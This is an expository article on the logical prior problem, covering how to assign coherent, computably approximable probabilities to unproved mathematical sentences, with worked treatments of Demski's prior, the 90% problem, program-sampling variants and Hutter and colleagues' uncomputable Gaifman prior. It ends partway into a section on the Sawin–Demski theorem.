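# The logical prior problem: coherent probabilities over mathematical sentences

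## What it means to give a mathematical sentence a probability

The logical prior problem is the question of which probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities should respect the logical relations between sentences, and some algorithm should be able to approach them, even if none can compute them exactly. Logicians have studied probabilities over sentences since Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematical foundations of reliable AI systems, listed the choice of a "logical prior" among the open problems in its research agenda.

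*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) introduces the subject with the example of a box. A ball goes in through one chute and comes out through one of two others, and in between is a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job by a long chain of steps. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to predict where the ball will come out, by listing the possible machines, assigning each a probability, and working out what each would do. If she has the blueprint, she may still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing all the steps takes longer than she has. This is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she believes. Under that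 assumption, anyone with the blueprint already knows where the ball will come out.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the digit of π in decimal place 10^100. A short program would eventually compute this digit, but nobody has the computing power to run it that far. Most people would put the chance that the digit is a 7 at about one in ten, even though nothing about it is random. Mathematicians make subtler guesses of the same sort. Before anyone has tried any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

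Evidence can even change such probabilities in the usual way. In the discussion under Yuan's post, David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone and is 50% sure of it. A friend tells her that if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula has to pass this test. Say there is a 10% chance that the formula is wrong and passes anyway. Bayes' theorem then raises her confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. This seems sensible, even though both the formula and the test result already followed from things she knew.

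### Sentences, theories and models

The probabilities are usually assigned to sentences of first-order logic, a formal language with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", plus some symbols for the subject at hand. For arithmetic the symbols are zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. A sentence has no free variables, so "for every x, either x or x + 1 is even" is a sentence but "x is even" is not. A theory is a set of sentences that serve as axioms, and a proof is a finite list of steps from the axioms by fixed rules. A model of the theory is a structure in which all the axioms hold. Every sentence is either true or false in a given model, and by Gödel's completeness theorem the sentences provable from a theory are exactly those true in all its models.

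Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has infinitely many axioms because induction needs a separate axiom for each property the language can express. PA can also express claims about computation. For any program, there is a sentence of PA expressing that the program halts with output 7. If the program does halt with output 7, PA proves that sentence, because the step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. If PA proves nothing false, it is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor refute some sentences, including the one that expresses its own consistency.

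That sentence, "for every n, n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", is Π1, meaning that it has the form "for every n, R(n)", where a computation can check R for any given n. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is also Π1. A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking finitely many cases can't prove it. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m with R(n, m)", for example "for every n there is a larger m such that m and m + 2 are both prime". Checking cases can't prove or refute a Π2 sentence. Even if the search for a suitable m has failed so far, a larger m may work.

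### Coherence

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines a coherent assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences by two rules. Let P be a function that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, and let T be a theory, such as PA.

1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar rules follow. "φ or not φ" is a theorem and its two halves exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) is at most 1. Substituting 1 − P(ψ) for P(not ψ) gives P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), which means a sentence is never more probable than its consequences.

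With only two sentences A and B in play, a coherent assignment is just a set of weights on the rows of a truth table:

| A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.2 |
| false | true | 0.4 |
| false | false | 0.1 |

Adding up the row weights gives P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.7 and P(A or B) = 0.9. Suppose T proves "A implies B". The row where A is true and B is false contradicts T, so its weight has to be 0. If the other three rows keep their proportions, their weights become 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, so P(A) drops to 0.375 and P(B) rises to 0.875.

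Gaifman's 1964 theorem does the same for all sentences at once. If we list the sentences of the language, the first splits the table into two rows, the second splits each of those into two, and so on. Coherence guarantees that each row's weight is the sum of the weights of the two rows it splits into, and that any row T refutes has weight zero. An infinite row gives a truth value to every sentence in the language. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so if every finite part of the row is consistent with T, the whole row is too. The sentences it marks true then form a complete consistent theory containing T. The weights on the finite rows determine a unique probability distribution over these theories. Conversely, if P(φ) is the probability that a theory drawn from such a distribution contains φ, then P is coherent. Coherent assignments therefore correspond one-to-one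 with probability distributions over complete consistent extensions of T. Yuan states the theorem in terms of models, with P(φ) as the probability that φ is true in a randomly drawn model of T.

### A reasoner who has finished thinking

This result leaves no room for uncertainty about the digit of π. The program that computes the digit halts, so PA proves the one correct sentence of the form "the digit is d" and refutes the other nine. Every assignment that is coherent with respect to PA therefore gives probability 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the rest, so the sensible answer of one in ten is incoherent. Coherent assignments also give probability 1 to the true output of every other computation that halts. Uncertainty can remain only about sentences that PA can't settle, such as its own consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a coherent assignment represents what a reasoner could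 know after thinking forever. Yuan notes that she can still learn something, because if she comes to believe that PA is consistent, she can rule out the models in which it isn't. But she can't change her mind by computing more digits.

The classic argument for coherence has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reports that the philosopher Ellery Eells thought this asks too much, since the bookie only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose the reasoner pays 10 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the distant digit is a 7. If the digit is a 4, she is certain to lose money, and a bookie who has computed the digit knows this. It seems harsh to call her irrational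 for buying the ticket. Eells and Ian Hacking wanted a weaker test of exploitability, and logical induction, a framework from 2016, provides one.

No algorithm, however slow, can compute an assignment that is coherent with respect to PA. Suppose an algorithm could estimate P(φ) to within 1/4 for every sentence φ. Let D be a program that has access to its own code and uses the algorithm to estimate the probability of "D outputs 1". If the estimate is 1/2 or more, D outputs 0; otherwise D outputs 1. Either way D halts, so PA proves what its output is. If D outputs 0, then P("D outputs 1") is 0, but the estimate was at least 1/2. If D outputs 1, then P("D outputs 1") is 1, but the estimate was below 1/2. Both errors exceed 1/4, so no such algorithm exists.

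An algorithm can still approximate a coherent assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues define an approximation scheme as a program M that takes a stage n and a sentence φ and returns a fraction M_n(φ) between 0 and 1. P is computably approximable if there is such an M for which M_n(φ) converges to P(φ) for every sentence φ as n grows. In general, we cannot compute how close M_n(φ) is to P(φ). With a computable bound on the error, we could run M until it came within 1/4 of the limit, which the argument about D rules out.

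Convergence constrains M very little at any stage one might actually reach. M would still converge if it gave "the digit is a 7" probability 0.99 for a trillion years, then finished the computation and gave it 0 from then on.

### What MIRI asked for

Soares and Fallenstein divide the problem in two and first ask what an "impossible possibility" is. The owner of the blueprint thinks the ball might come out of either chute. One of these outcomes is logically impossible, but she doesn't know which. The standard answer in the literature is that the possibilities are the complete consistent theories. A limited reasoner can't restrict herself to those, because she can't tell which they are. She can instead work with truth assignments that look consistent so far and discard each one when she finds a contradiction. In the table above, the row where A is true and B is false is a possibility for her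 until she finds the proof that A implies B.

The remaining question, the logical prior problem proper, is how much weight each possibility should get at the start, before any contradictions have turned up. Soares and Fallenstein think that refining such a prior to get better and better estimates for given sentences contains the whole problem of logical uncertainty in miniature. They took the subject further in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015). According to its abstract, printed in MIRI's announcement *New report*, "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists".

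The usual first requirement for a satisfactory prior is coherence. The agenda adds that the prior should be computably approximable, since a limited reasoner has to be able to start from a rough version and improve it.

According to the agenda, the prior should also give positive probability to the set of complete extensions of PA. Coherence with respect to pure logic does not guarantee this. For example, a prior could give probability 1 to every sentence true in a toy world whose only number is 0, and probability 0 to all others. This prior is coherent, and it is easy to compute because "for every" ranges over a single object. But it is useless for arithmetic, since it gives probability 0 to PA's axiom that 0 comes after no number.

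Hutter and colleagues, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), ask that a prior be non-dogmatic: every sentence that is true in some model should get positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. This doesn't guarantee that Peano arithmetic (PA) gets positive probability. PA has infinitely many axioms, and the probability that the first n all hold could shrink like 1/n, which is positive for every n but would give PA as a whole probability zero. The Gaifman condition also constrains the prior, by requiring the probability of "for every n, R(n)" to equal the limit of the probabilities of "R(0) and ... and R(n)". Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that it wasn't clear which properties a logical prior ought to have, or which it could have.

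When MIRI presented the 2015 report on an online forum, one reader doubted that a prior was the right thing to test. The reader argued that a prior can have properties that its computable approximations lack, and that a reasoner's probabilities change as it spends computing time on deduction. The desiderata should therefore apply to the limit of the entire algorithm that assigns the probabilities. Soares agreed about the algorithm but defended the desiderata as a test of whether an idea is worth pursuing. He expected that people would have to develop the prior and its approximation together. He preferred to look for a desirable limit first, with approximation in mind, but granted that one could also start with the approximation.

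The reader's objection is arguably stronger than the reply allows. Every requirement above concerns the limit P, so a scheme can converge to a P that meets them all and still give a sentence probability 0.99 for a trillion years first. Garrabrant and colleagues apply their main condition, inductive coherence, to the guesses themselves. Suppose a program can write out the nth sentence of each of three sequences in time polynomial in n, and PA proves for each n that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. Then the sum of the probabilities that M assigns to those three sentences at stage n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long for M to have found by then. A scheme that meets the full definition of inductive coherence also converges to a coherent assignment.

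For π, this means that once n is large, the ten probabilities for the digit in place 10^n must add up to nearly 1 at stage n, long before anyone could compute the digit. The definition does not require the ten to be equal. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that satisfies the definition, which they obtained by modifying one that Abram Demski proposed in 2012.

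## Demski's prior: building a theory from random sentences

Abram Demski started from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, a prior for predicting sequences of bits. The prior probability of a bit sequence is the chance that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, produces output beginning with that sequence when its input is random coin flips. For any computable distribution P, there is a fixed α > 0 such that the universal prior gives every sequence x a probability greater than α times P(x). So even if P is exactly right, someone who uses the universal prior instead needs only a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach the same conclusions.

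Demski gives two reasons in *Logical Prior Probability* why the universal prior does not work for mathematical sentences. Suppose we number the sentences, let bit n record whether the nth sentence is true, and condition on the bits for the sentences we already accept. The prior ignores the logical relations between sentences, so it gives positive probability to sequences that mark both A and not-A as true. For the same reason, accepting some axioms does not raise their consequences to probability 1.

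The other reason is that the programs behind the universal prior print their bits in order. A program can list all the consequences of some axioms by searching through proofs, but it finds them in the order of the search. To print bit 40 before bit 41, it would have to decide whether the 40th sentence follows from the axioms, and no program can decide this in general.

One could let programs print bits in any order, as pairs such as (40, 1) for "bit 40 is 1". A program might then print (40, 1) and later (40, 0), so Demski considers three rules for conflicts: count the earliest pair, throw out any program that contradicts itself, or count the latest pair. The last rule gives a prior that no algorithm can approximate. None of the three rules enforces logical consistency, since a program can mark both A and not-A as true without printing conflicting pairs.

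### The construction

Demski therefore builds the logic into the random process. A random grammar G assembles each sentence piece by piece, choosing among pieces such as "and", "not", "for every" and predicate symbols with fixed probabilities. The language has infinitely many predicate and function symbols, which G numbers digit by digit. At each step, G either adds one of the ten digits or stops, and each of these eleven options has probability 1/11, so the number 7 has probability 1/121 and 123 has probability 1/14,641. Every additional piece lowers a sentence's probability, so G tends to produce short sentences.

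The process draws a sentence from G, keeps it if it is consistent with everything kept so far, discards it otherwise, and continues forever. The prior probability P(S) is the chance that the process ever keeps S.

If a sentence never conflicts with the kept ones, the process eventually keeps it. If G draws the sentence with probability w each time, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − w)^n, which goes to 0. The kept sentences can never rule out both S and not-S, because then they would contradict each other. So with probability 1, the process eventually keeps either S or not-S for every S, and the kept sentences form a complete, consistent theory.

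*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses an older method, Lindenbaum's construction, which goes through the sentences in a fixed order and adds each one that is consistent with those already added. This also gives a coherent and computably approximable assignment, but every probability in it is 0 or 1, even for sentences that PA can't settle. The paper calls one such assignment "rather unsatisfying" as a prior. Demski's process can give the sentences PA can't settle probabilities between 0 and 1, because it draws sentences in a random order and different runs settle them differently.

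### The proof of coherence

Demski states coherence as four rules and checks each of them against the process.

1. *If A is refutable, P(A) = 0.* The process discards every sentence that leads to a contradiction.
2. *If A is provable, P(A) = 1.* A provable sentence never conflicts with a consistent set, so every run eventually keeps it.
3. *If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B).* Once a run has kept A, anything that contradicts B also contradicts A, so the run discards it. B therefore stays available until the run draws it, and every run that keeps A also keeps B.
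4. *P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).* A run that keeps A or keeps B also keeps "A or B". Conversely, a run that keeps "A or B" can't go on to keep both not-A and not-B, so it keeps A or B. By the same reasoning, a run keeps "A and B" exactly when it keeps both. The rule is then the usual one for overlapping events: adding P(A) and P(B) counts the runs with both sentences twice.

### A toy case

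Suppose G can draw only five sentences: A with probability 0.4, not-A with 0.2, B with 0.2, not-B with 0.1, and "A implies B" with 0.1. Without the implication, the theory would include whichever of A and not-A was drawn first, and likewise for B and not-B. A and B would each be included with probability 2/3.

With the implication, the outcome depends on which sentence comes first:

| First sentence | Chance | P(A) from there | P(B) from there |
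|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3/0.4 = 0.750 |
| not-A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2/0.3 = 0.667 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 | 1 |
| not-B | 0.1 | 0.4/0.7 = 0.571 | 0 |
| A implies B | 0.1 | 0.593 | 0.815 |

After A is drawn, drawing either B or "A implies B" makes B true, with a total weight of 0.3, and only drawing not-B makes it false, with a weight of 0.1. After not-B is drawn, drawing A makes A true, with a weight of 0.4, and drawing either not-A or the implication makes it false, with a total weight of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. After either not-A or B is drawn, the implication is already true, so drawing it changes nothing.

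If the implication is drawn first, the other four sentences have a total weight of 0.9. Drawing A next also makes B true, and drawing not-B makes A false. If not-A is drawn, B still has a 2/3 chance of being true, and if B is drawn, A still has a 2/3 chance. So P(A) = (0.4 + 0.2 × 2/3)/0.9 = 0.593 and P(B) = (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 2/3)/0.9 = 0.815.

Weighting the rows by their chances:

P(A) = 0.4 + 0 + 0.133 + 0.057 + 0.059 ≈ 0.650

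P(B) = 0.3 + 0.133 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.081 ≈ 0.715

The possibility of drawing the implication lowers the probability of A and raises the probability of B. If the implication were a theorem, both probabilities would move further in the same directions.

### Approximating the prior

No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's algorithm runs an imperfect version many times. To estimate P(A), it starts with an empty list and a time limit t. It draws a sentence, adds it to the list, and searches up to time t for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the sentence. When the list contains A or not-A, the run ends and the algorithm records which one it was. It then raises t by one and starts again with an empty list. The estimate is the fraction of runs that ended with A.

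(The printed pseudocode ends a run as soon as it draws A, even if it has just rejected A. That would give 0.667 in the toy case. The comments beside the code describe the version above.)

The share converges to P(A) because every contradiction has a proof of some finite length. For any small error, say 1%, there is a finite number of draws from a finite stock of sentences that settles A in at least 99% of ideal runs. Only finitely many lists can arise in those runs, so some time limit is long enough to detect every inconsistent one. Once t passes that limit, the imperfect runs match the ideal ones at least 99% of the time. The earlier runs may be wrong, but they become a smaller and smaller fraction of the total. A thousand bad runs out of a million, for example, can shift the share by at most 0.1%. Nobody can compute in advance how large t has to be.

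Demski also sees some merit in the early estimates. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find in time t, the algorithm treats the sentence like any other unproved one, and evidence can still change its probability. For example, the probability of "for every x, S(x)" will tend to rise as more instances turn out true. Demski adds that making this precise would take further assumptions about the approximation.

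### Universal laws and Peano arithmetic

Demski concedes that the probability of a universal law does not rise to 1, however many instances one confirms. With a spare predicate "ordinary" and a spare constant c, one can write a single sentence stating that 0 is ordinary, the number after an ordinary number is ordinary, every ordinary number has property S, and c does not have S. This sentence implies S(0), S(1), S(2) and every later instance, but it contradicts the law "for every n, S(n)". If nothing else constrains S, the sentence is consistent, so the process can draw it first, and it has some positive probability ε.

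By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the law after n confirmed instances is P(law) divided by the probability of those instances, which never drops below P(law) + ε. For example, if P(law) is 0.01 and ε is 0.002, the law's probability can never exceed 0.01/0.012, or about 83%. The prior therefore violates the Gaifman condition. Demski remarks that this fits the meaning of first-order logic, which allows such extra objects, but seems undesirable in other settings.

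In its agenda, MIRI asked for a prior that gives positive probability to the complete extensions of PA, and it called Demski's prior not fully satisfactory without applying this test to it. The prior passes in Demski's own language because that language has spare symbols beyond the vocabulary of arithmetic. Without them, no finite consistent set of sentences implies all of PA's axioms. Suppose one spare symbol expresses "x belongs to set number y". A finite list of axioms can then guarantee a set for every property that arithmetic can define, by requiring that complements, intersections and a few other combinations of sets are also sets. One more axiom states induction for all sets. The conjunction of these axioms and the basic rules for addition and multiplication is a single sentence that implies every axiom of PA. This sentence is consistent if PA is, and the process has a tiny but positive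 chance of drawing it first.

This argument fails if the language has only the symbols of arithmetic. At every stage, some axiom of PA doesn't yet follow from the kept sentences, and the process might draw its negation first. The probability that this never happens might still be positive, but the construction doesn't guarantee it.

It is also uncertain how much of the universal prior's strength Demski's prior keeps. Demski encodes bit sequences as sentences and conjectures that the result is "exponentially equivalent" to the universal prior that excludes self-contradicting programs, meaning that each needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs, for example 300 bits instead of 100. A program can draw random sentences and print whatever follows from them, so the universal prior covers Demski's. Conversely, first-order logic can describe any computation, but the descriptions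 may be long, so Demski expects a constant multiple rather than a fixed extra amount. He only sketches this argument and does not prove the conjecture.

### The 90% problem

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano raised a different objection, which Hahn wrote up in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. The participants wanted a prior to respect statistics. Given that 90% of a long list of sentences are true, the prior should assign each sentence on the list a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires otherwise.

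Suppose no axioms mention the predicate Q, and G draws Q(n) and not-Q(n) equally often, so that each has probability 1/2. We then condition on X, the sentence that Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. Hahn's hard instance is Q(c), where c is the number formed by the last hundred digits of the integer part of π × 7^(7^(7^7)). Nobody can compute c, so 0.9 seems the only sensible probability for Q(c) given X, but according to Hahn, the prior gives about 0.5.

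X is consistent with both Q(c) and not-Q(c), so the process keeps whichever it draws first, and each is equally likely. Other instances are decided the same way until the process has used up the 10^99 exceptions that X allows, which takes about 2 × 10^99 instances. The remaining 8 × 10^99 must then be true. The average probability over all instances is still 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But the process tends to reach instances with short descriptions first, and the formula for c is short, so Q(c) is probably decided while both outcomes are still equally likely.

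The same thing happens when exactly nine of ten instances are true. If the process always settles them in the order Q(1), Q(2), Q(3) and so on, the exception is Q(1) with probability 1/2, Q(2) with probability 1/4 and Q(3) with probability 1/8. The probabilities of Q(1), Q(2) and Q(3) are then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, although they differ only in their place in the order.

In nearly all the runs that satisfy X, the process early on drew X or something that implies it, and the coin flips followed. X is a fairly short sentence, and the process is far more likely to draw it outright than to make 90% of the instances true by flipping fair coins, which would happen with a probability of only about 1 in 10^(1.6 × 10^99). If all the instances were independent fair coins, conditioning on X would make every pattern with 90% true equally likely, and Q(c) would be exactly 0.9.

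A better objection is that some of these runs contain a simple law, such as "Q holds for exactly the numbers not divisible by 10", which implies X and settles Q(c). The true probability of Q(c) is then an average over runs with such laws and runs without them, and only the latter give 0.5. Hahn's 0.5 ignores the laws, so the exact number may well be different. But the problem remains even when the laws are included. Suppose someone has checked a great many instances and found 90% of them true in no discernible pattern. That evidence refutes the simple laws, and nothing in the prior makes the unchecked instances with short descriptions 90% likely.

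Giving all sentences the same drawing weight would remove the bias, but this is impossible for an infinite language, and for a finite one it would lose the preference for simple theories. The workshop produced other, unfinished ideas. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent assignment that maximises a quantity like entropy. Hahn thought it more promising to condition on a different sentence: "a random instance, drawn with the prior's own weights, is true with probability 90%". The language can't express those weights, so one would first have to add symbols for them.

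### Sampling programs instead of sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep Demski's process but draw random programs instead of single sentences. They start from a theory T, such as PA, feed random bits to a universal machine, and read its output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the entire list is consistent with T and the sentences already added, they add it. Otherwise they discard the whole list and draw again. As before, the probability of a sentence is the chance that it is ever added.

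This handles infinitely many axioms directly. A program of L bits that prints the axioms of PA comes up first with probability at least 2^−L, so PA gets positive probability even if T is empty and the language has no spare symbols. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes giving positive probability to such infinite lists as the key advance over Demski's original prior.

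The change also makes the approximation inductively coherent. So if T proves that exactly one of three sentences is true, their probabilities approach a total of 1 along any quickly computable sequences, meaning those a program can write out in polynomial time. The full definition adds two conditions on the guesses M_n:

1. The probability M_n gives to a fixed contradiction goes to 0.
2. If φ_1, φ_2, ... is quickly computable and T proves that each sentence implies the next, M_n(φ_n) converges.

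Suppose one of the three sequences consists of theorems φ_n and the other two repeat a fixed contradiction. The contradiction's probability goes to 0, so M_n(φ_n) must go to 1, even if the shortest proof of φ_n is far too long to find by stage n. If T proves the nth sentences of two quickly computable sequences equivalent, the gap between their probabilities goes to 0. If the sentences φ_n of one such sequence are mutually exclusive, M_n(φ_n) goes to 0.

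Sampling programs achieves this for theorems through a short program that prints the sequence. For large n, this program is almost certain to be among those drawn early on. It prints only theorems, so its output can conflict only with lists that are inconsistent with T, and by a late enough stage the approximation has found the contradictions in any such lists drawn before it. From then on, each new theorem is added as the program prints it, without a separate proof. In Demski's version, each theorem has to be added individually, and its negation may be added instead if the theorem's proof is long.

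Garrabrant and colleagues also prevent runs from getting stuck. In Demski's algorithm, a hidden contradiction in the list can make both A and not-A fail the consistency check, so the run never ends. Garrabrant and colleagues' check rejects a set as soon as it can refute both adding some sentence and adding that sentence's negation. The algorithm is still far too slow to be practical. At stage n it averages over every way of filling 2^n strings of 2^n bits each, which is 2^1024 combinations at stage 5.

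The 90% problem remains because the shortest program that prints only Q(c) and the shortest that prints only not-Q(c) have almost the same length, so after X the two still have nearly equal chances. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the same gap for computations. Suppose a series of computations outputs 1 in a tenth of cases, and no polynomial-time method predicts them better than always guessing 1/10. A good predictor should then settle on 1/10 for each case it can't yet compute, but Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect this from an inductively coherent M. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that MIRI researchers could achieve either property separately but found it difficult to achieve both at once.

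This variant has the same problem with universal laws as the original. A short program can print S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on, along with the sentence "not every n has S". If this list is consistent with T, it has positive probability, so the probability of "every n has S" stays below 1 no matter how many instances we confirm.

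## Hutter and colleagues' prior, and why no algorithm can approximate one like it

Someone who has checked the first billion even numbers above 2, and found that each is the sum of two primes, will be more confident that every even number above 2 is. Under Demski's prior, this confidence can rise only so far, because the prior keeps some probability on a counterexample that no amount of checking would reach. Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther wanted confidence in a true law to approach certainty as the number of confirmed instances grows. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, they work out the conditions a prior must meet for this and prove that such priors exist.

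### What it takes to learn a law

After some instances of a law are confirmed, the law's probability is P(law) divided by the prior probability that all those instances hold. This denominator cannot rise as more instances are confirmed. If P(law) is 0.01 and the denominator falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.02, the law's probability rises from 2% to 10% to 50%. It approaches 100% if the denominator keeps falling towards 0.01. With Demski's prior, the denominator can level off above 0.01, in which case the law's probability does not approach 100%.

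The Gaifman condition closes the gap, because it requires the probability of the instances to fall all the way to P(law) in the limit.

The instances cover everything the language can name, which in arithmetic is every number.

The Gaifman condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose S(n) means that the nth toss of a coin lands heads, and the prior treats the tosses as fair and independent. The denominators, the probabilities that the first n tosses all land heads, are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Their limit is 0, so the Gaifman condition gives probability 0 to the law that every toss lands heads. That probability stays at 0 even after a billion heads in a row.

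So the law must also start with a positive probability. Hutter and colleagues take this requirement from Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century mathematician, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is close to zero. This implies that anything possible should get a positive probability. The strong form of this requirement is non-dogmatism, and Hutter and colleagues call priors that meet it strongly Cournot. Their weaker condition, plain Cournot, requires a positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model. In a separating model, any universal law that fails does so for some object the language can name. The ordinary natural numbers are a separating model for first-order arithmetic, since every number has a name.

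Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every law that has a separating model exactly when it meets both the Gaifman condition and the plain Cournot condition. One direction follows from the calculation above. For the other, any sentence ψ can be written as the law "for every x, ψ and x = x", so a prior that can confirm all such laws must give positive probability to every ψ that has a separating model.

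### The construction

To prove that such a prior exists, we list all the sentences that have a separating model as χ_1, χ_2, χ_3 and so on. For each χ_i, we choose one separating model in which it is true and give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights add up to 1. P(φ) is the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

This prior is Cournot because χ_i is true in its own model, so its probability is at least 1/(i(i + 1)). To see that the prior meets the Gaifman condition, take any law and consider the first 99 models, which have a total weight of exactly 99%. If the law fails in one of these models, it fails there for an object with a name. Choosing one such counterexample from each model where the law fails gives at most 99, so some finite list of instances includes them all. Once the instances checked include that list, "every instance so far holds" and "the law holds"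 have the same truth value in each of the 99 models, so their probabilities differ by at most 1%. Taking more models makes the difference arbitrarily small.

If we allow models that are not separating, the same recipe gives a strongly Cournot prior. But a law may then fail in one of the chosen models only for an object that no term names. Every instance of the law is true in that model, so conditioning on instances never removes the model's weight from the denominator, and the law's probability cannot approach 1.

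This construction is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which sentences have models. Hutter and colleagues treat the prior as a starting point for adding constraints. Given probabilities for certain sentences, they look for the assignment that matches them and differs least from the prior, as measured by relative entropy.

### The clash over consistency

A prior can't always be both Gaifman and strongly Cournot. Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a language that has a single name, a, and a single property, p. The sentence "a has p, but something lacks p" is true only in some models that contain an object without a name. Because a is the only name, the Gaifman condition makes "everything has p" exactly as probable as "a has p". So "a has p, but something lacks p" gets probability 0, whereas a strongly Cournot prior would have to give it a positive probability.

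In arithmetic, the clash arises with the Π1 sentence that expresses the consistency of PA. If PA is consistent, then for each n a computation can confirm that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, so PA proves every instance of the sentence. A coherent prior therefore assigns probability 1 to any finite conjunction of instances, and if it satisfies the Gaifman condition, it must also assign probability 1 to the consistency of PA.

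But PA can't prove its own consistency, so "PA is inconsistent" is true in some model of PA. Such a model contains nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, and so on, and in the model one of them encodes a proof of 0 = 1. A non-dogmatic prior has to give "PA is inconsistent" positive probability, and a Gaifman prior can't.

The Gaifman condition may give the right answer here, since nonstandard numbers are not what anyone means by the natural numbers, and PA is presumably consistent. The problem is that the condition also settles too many other questions.

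### From one law to all of arithmetic

Suppose a prior is coherent with respect to PA and also meets the Gaifman condition.

1. If "there is an n with R(n)" is true, PA proves it by checking the right n, so its probability is 1. False Π1 sentences therefore get probability 0.
2. If a Π1 sentence is true, PA proves all its instances, and the Gaifman condition gives it probability 1.
3. If "for every n there is an m with R(n, m)" is true, each instance has probability 1 by step 1, and the Gaifman condition gives the whole sentence probability 1. If it is false, some n has no such m. The Π1 sentence expressing this has probability 1 by step 2, which leaves 0 for the original.
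4. The same reasoning works for sentences with three alternating quantifiers, then four, and so on.

Every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. There is only one such prior, and it leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. For example, it gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.

No algorithm can approximate this prior. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the numbers that encode true sentences. If a program M approximated the prior, "φ is true" would be equivalent to "from some stage on, M_n(φ) stays above 1/2". A formula of arithmetic can express that condition, which would contradict Tarski's theorem.

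The argument also applies to Hutter and colleagues' prior, even though that prior starts from pure logic rather than PA. The basic rules for addition and multiplication fit into one sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers, so the prior gives this sentence positive probability. The four steps still hold conditional on it. An algorithm that approximated the prior would also approximate these conditional probabilities, because each is a ratio of two probabilities.

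Demski sketched the argument in July 2013 in Laurent's *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list thread about the paper. He concluded that the Gaifman condition seems useless for priors meant to capture uncertainty about mathematics. Hutter replied that his prior models induction, not uncertainty about true but unprovable sentences. Someone who isn't sure whether 1 + 1 = 2 can treat the Peano axioms as universal hypotheses and arithmetical facts as data, and the posterior will converge to 1. He also called the prior a "gold standard" to aim at, as Solomonoff's universal prior is for sequences. He thought any approximation would have to preserve the Gaifman condition for hypotheses of practical interest, and he knew of no other method that gets this right.

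The first reply fairly describes the prior's purpose. But the logical prior problem is about uncertainty over arithmetic, and this prior leaves none once a reasoner accepts the axioms. The comparison with Solomonoff is weaker, as Hutter partly concedes, because an algorithm can approach Solomonoff's prior in the limit but not Hutter's. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list computability first among their requirements for a method of assigning and refining probabilities, and they reject Hutter's proposal because it fails that requirement.

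### The Sawin–Demski theorem

One might keep the Gaifman condition only for the simplest laws, the Π1 sentences. PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so a coherent prior already gives each instance probability 1, and conditioning on the instances changes nothing. The reduced condition therefore requires the prior to give every true Π1 sentence probability 1 from the start.

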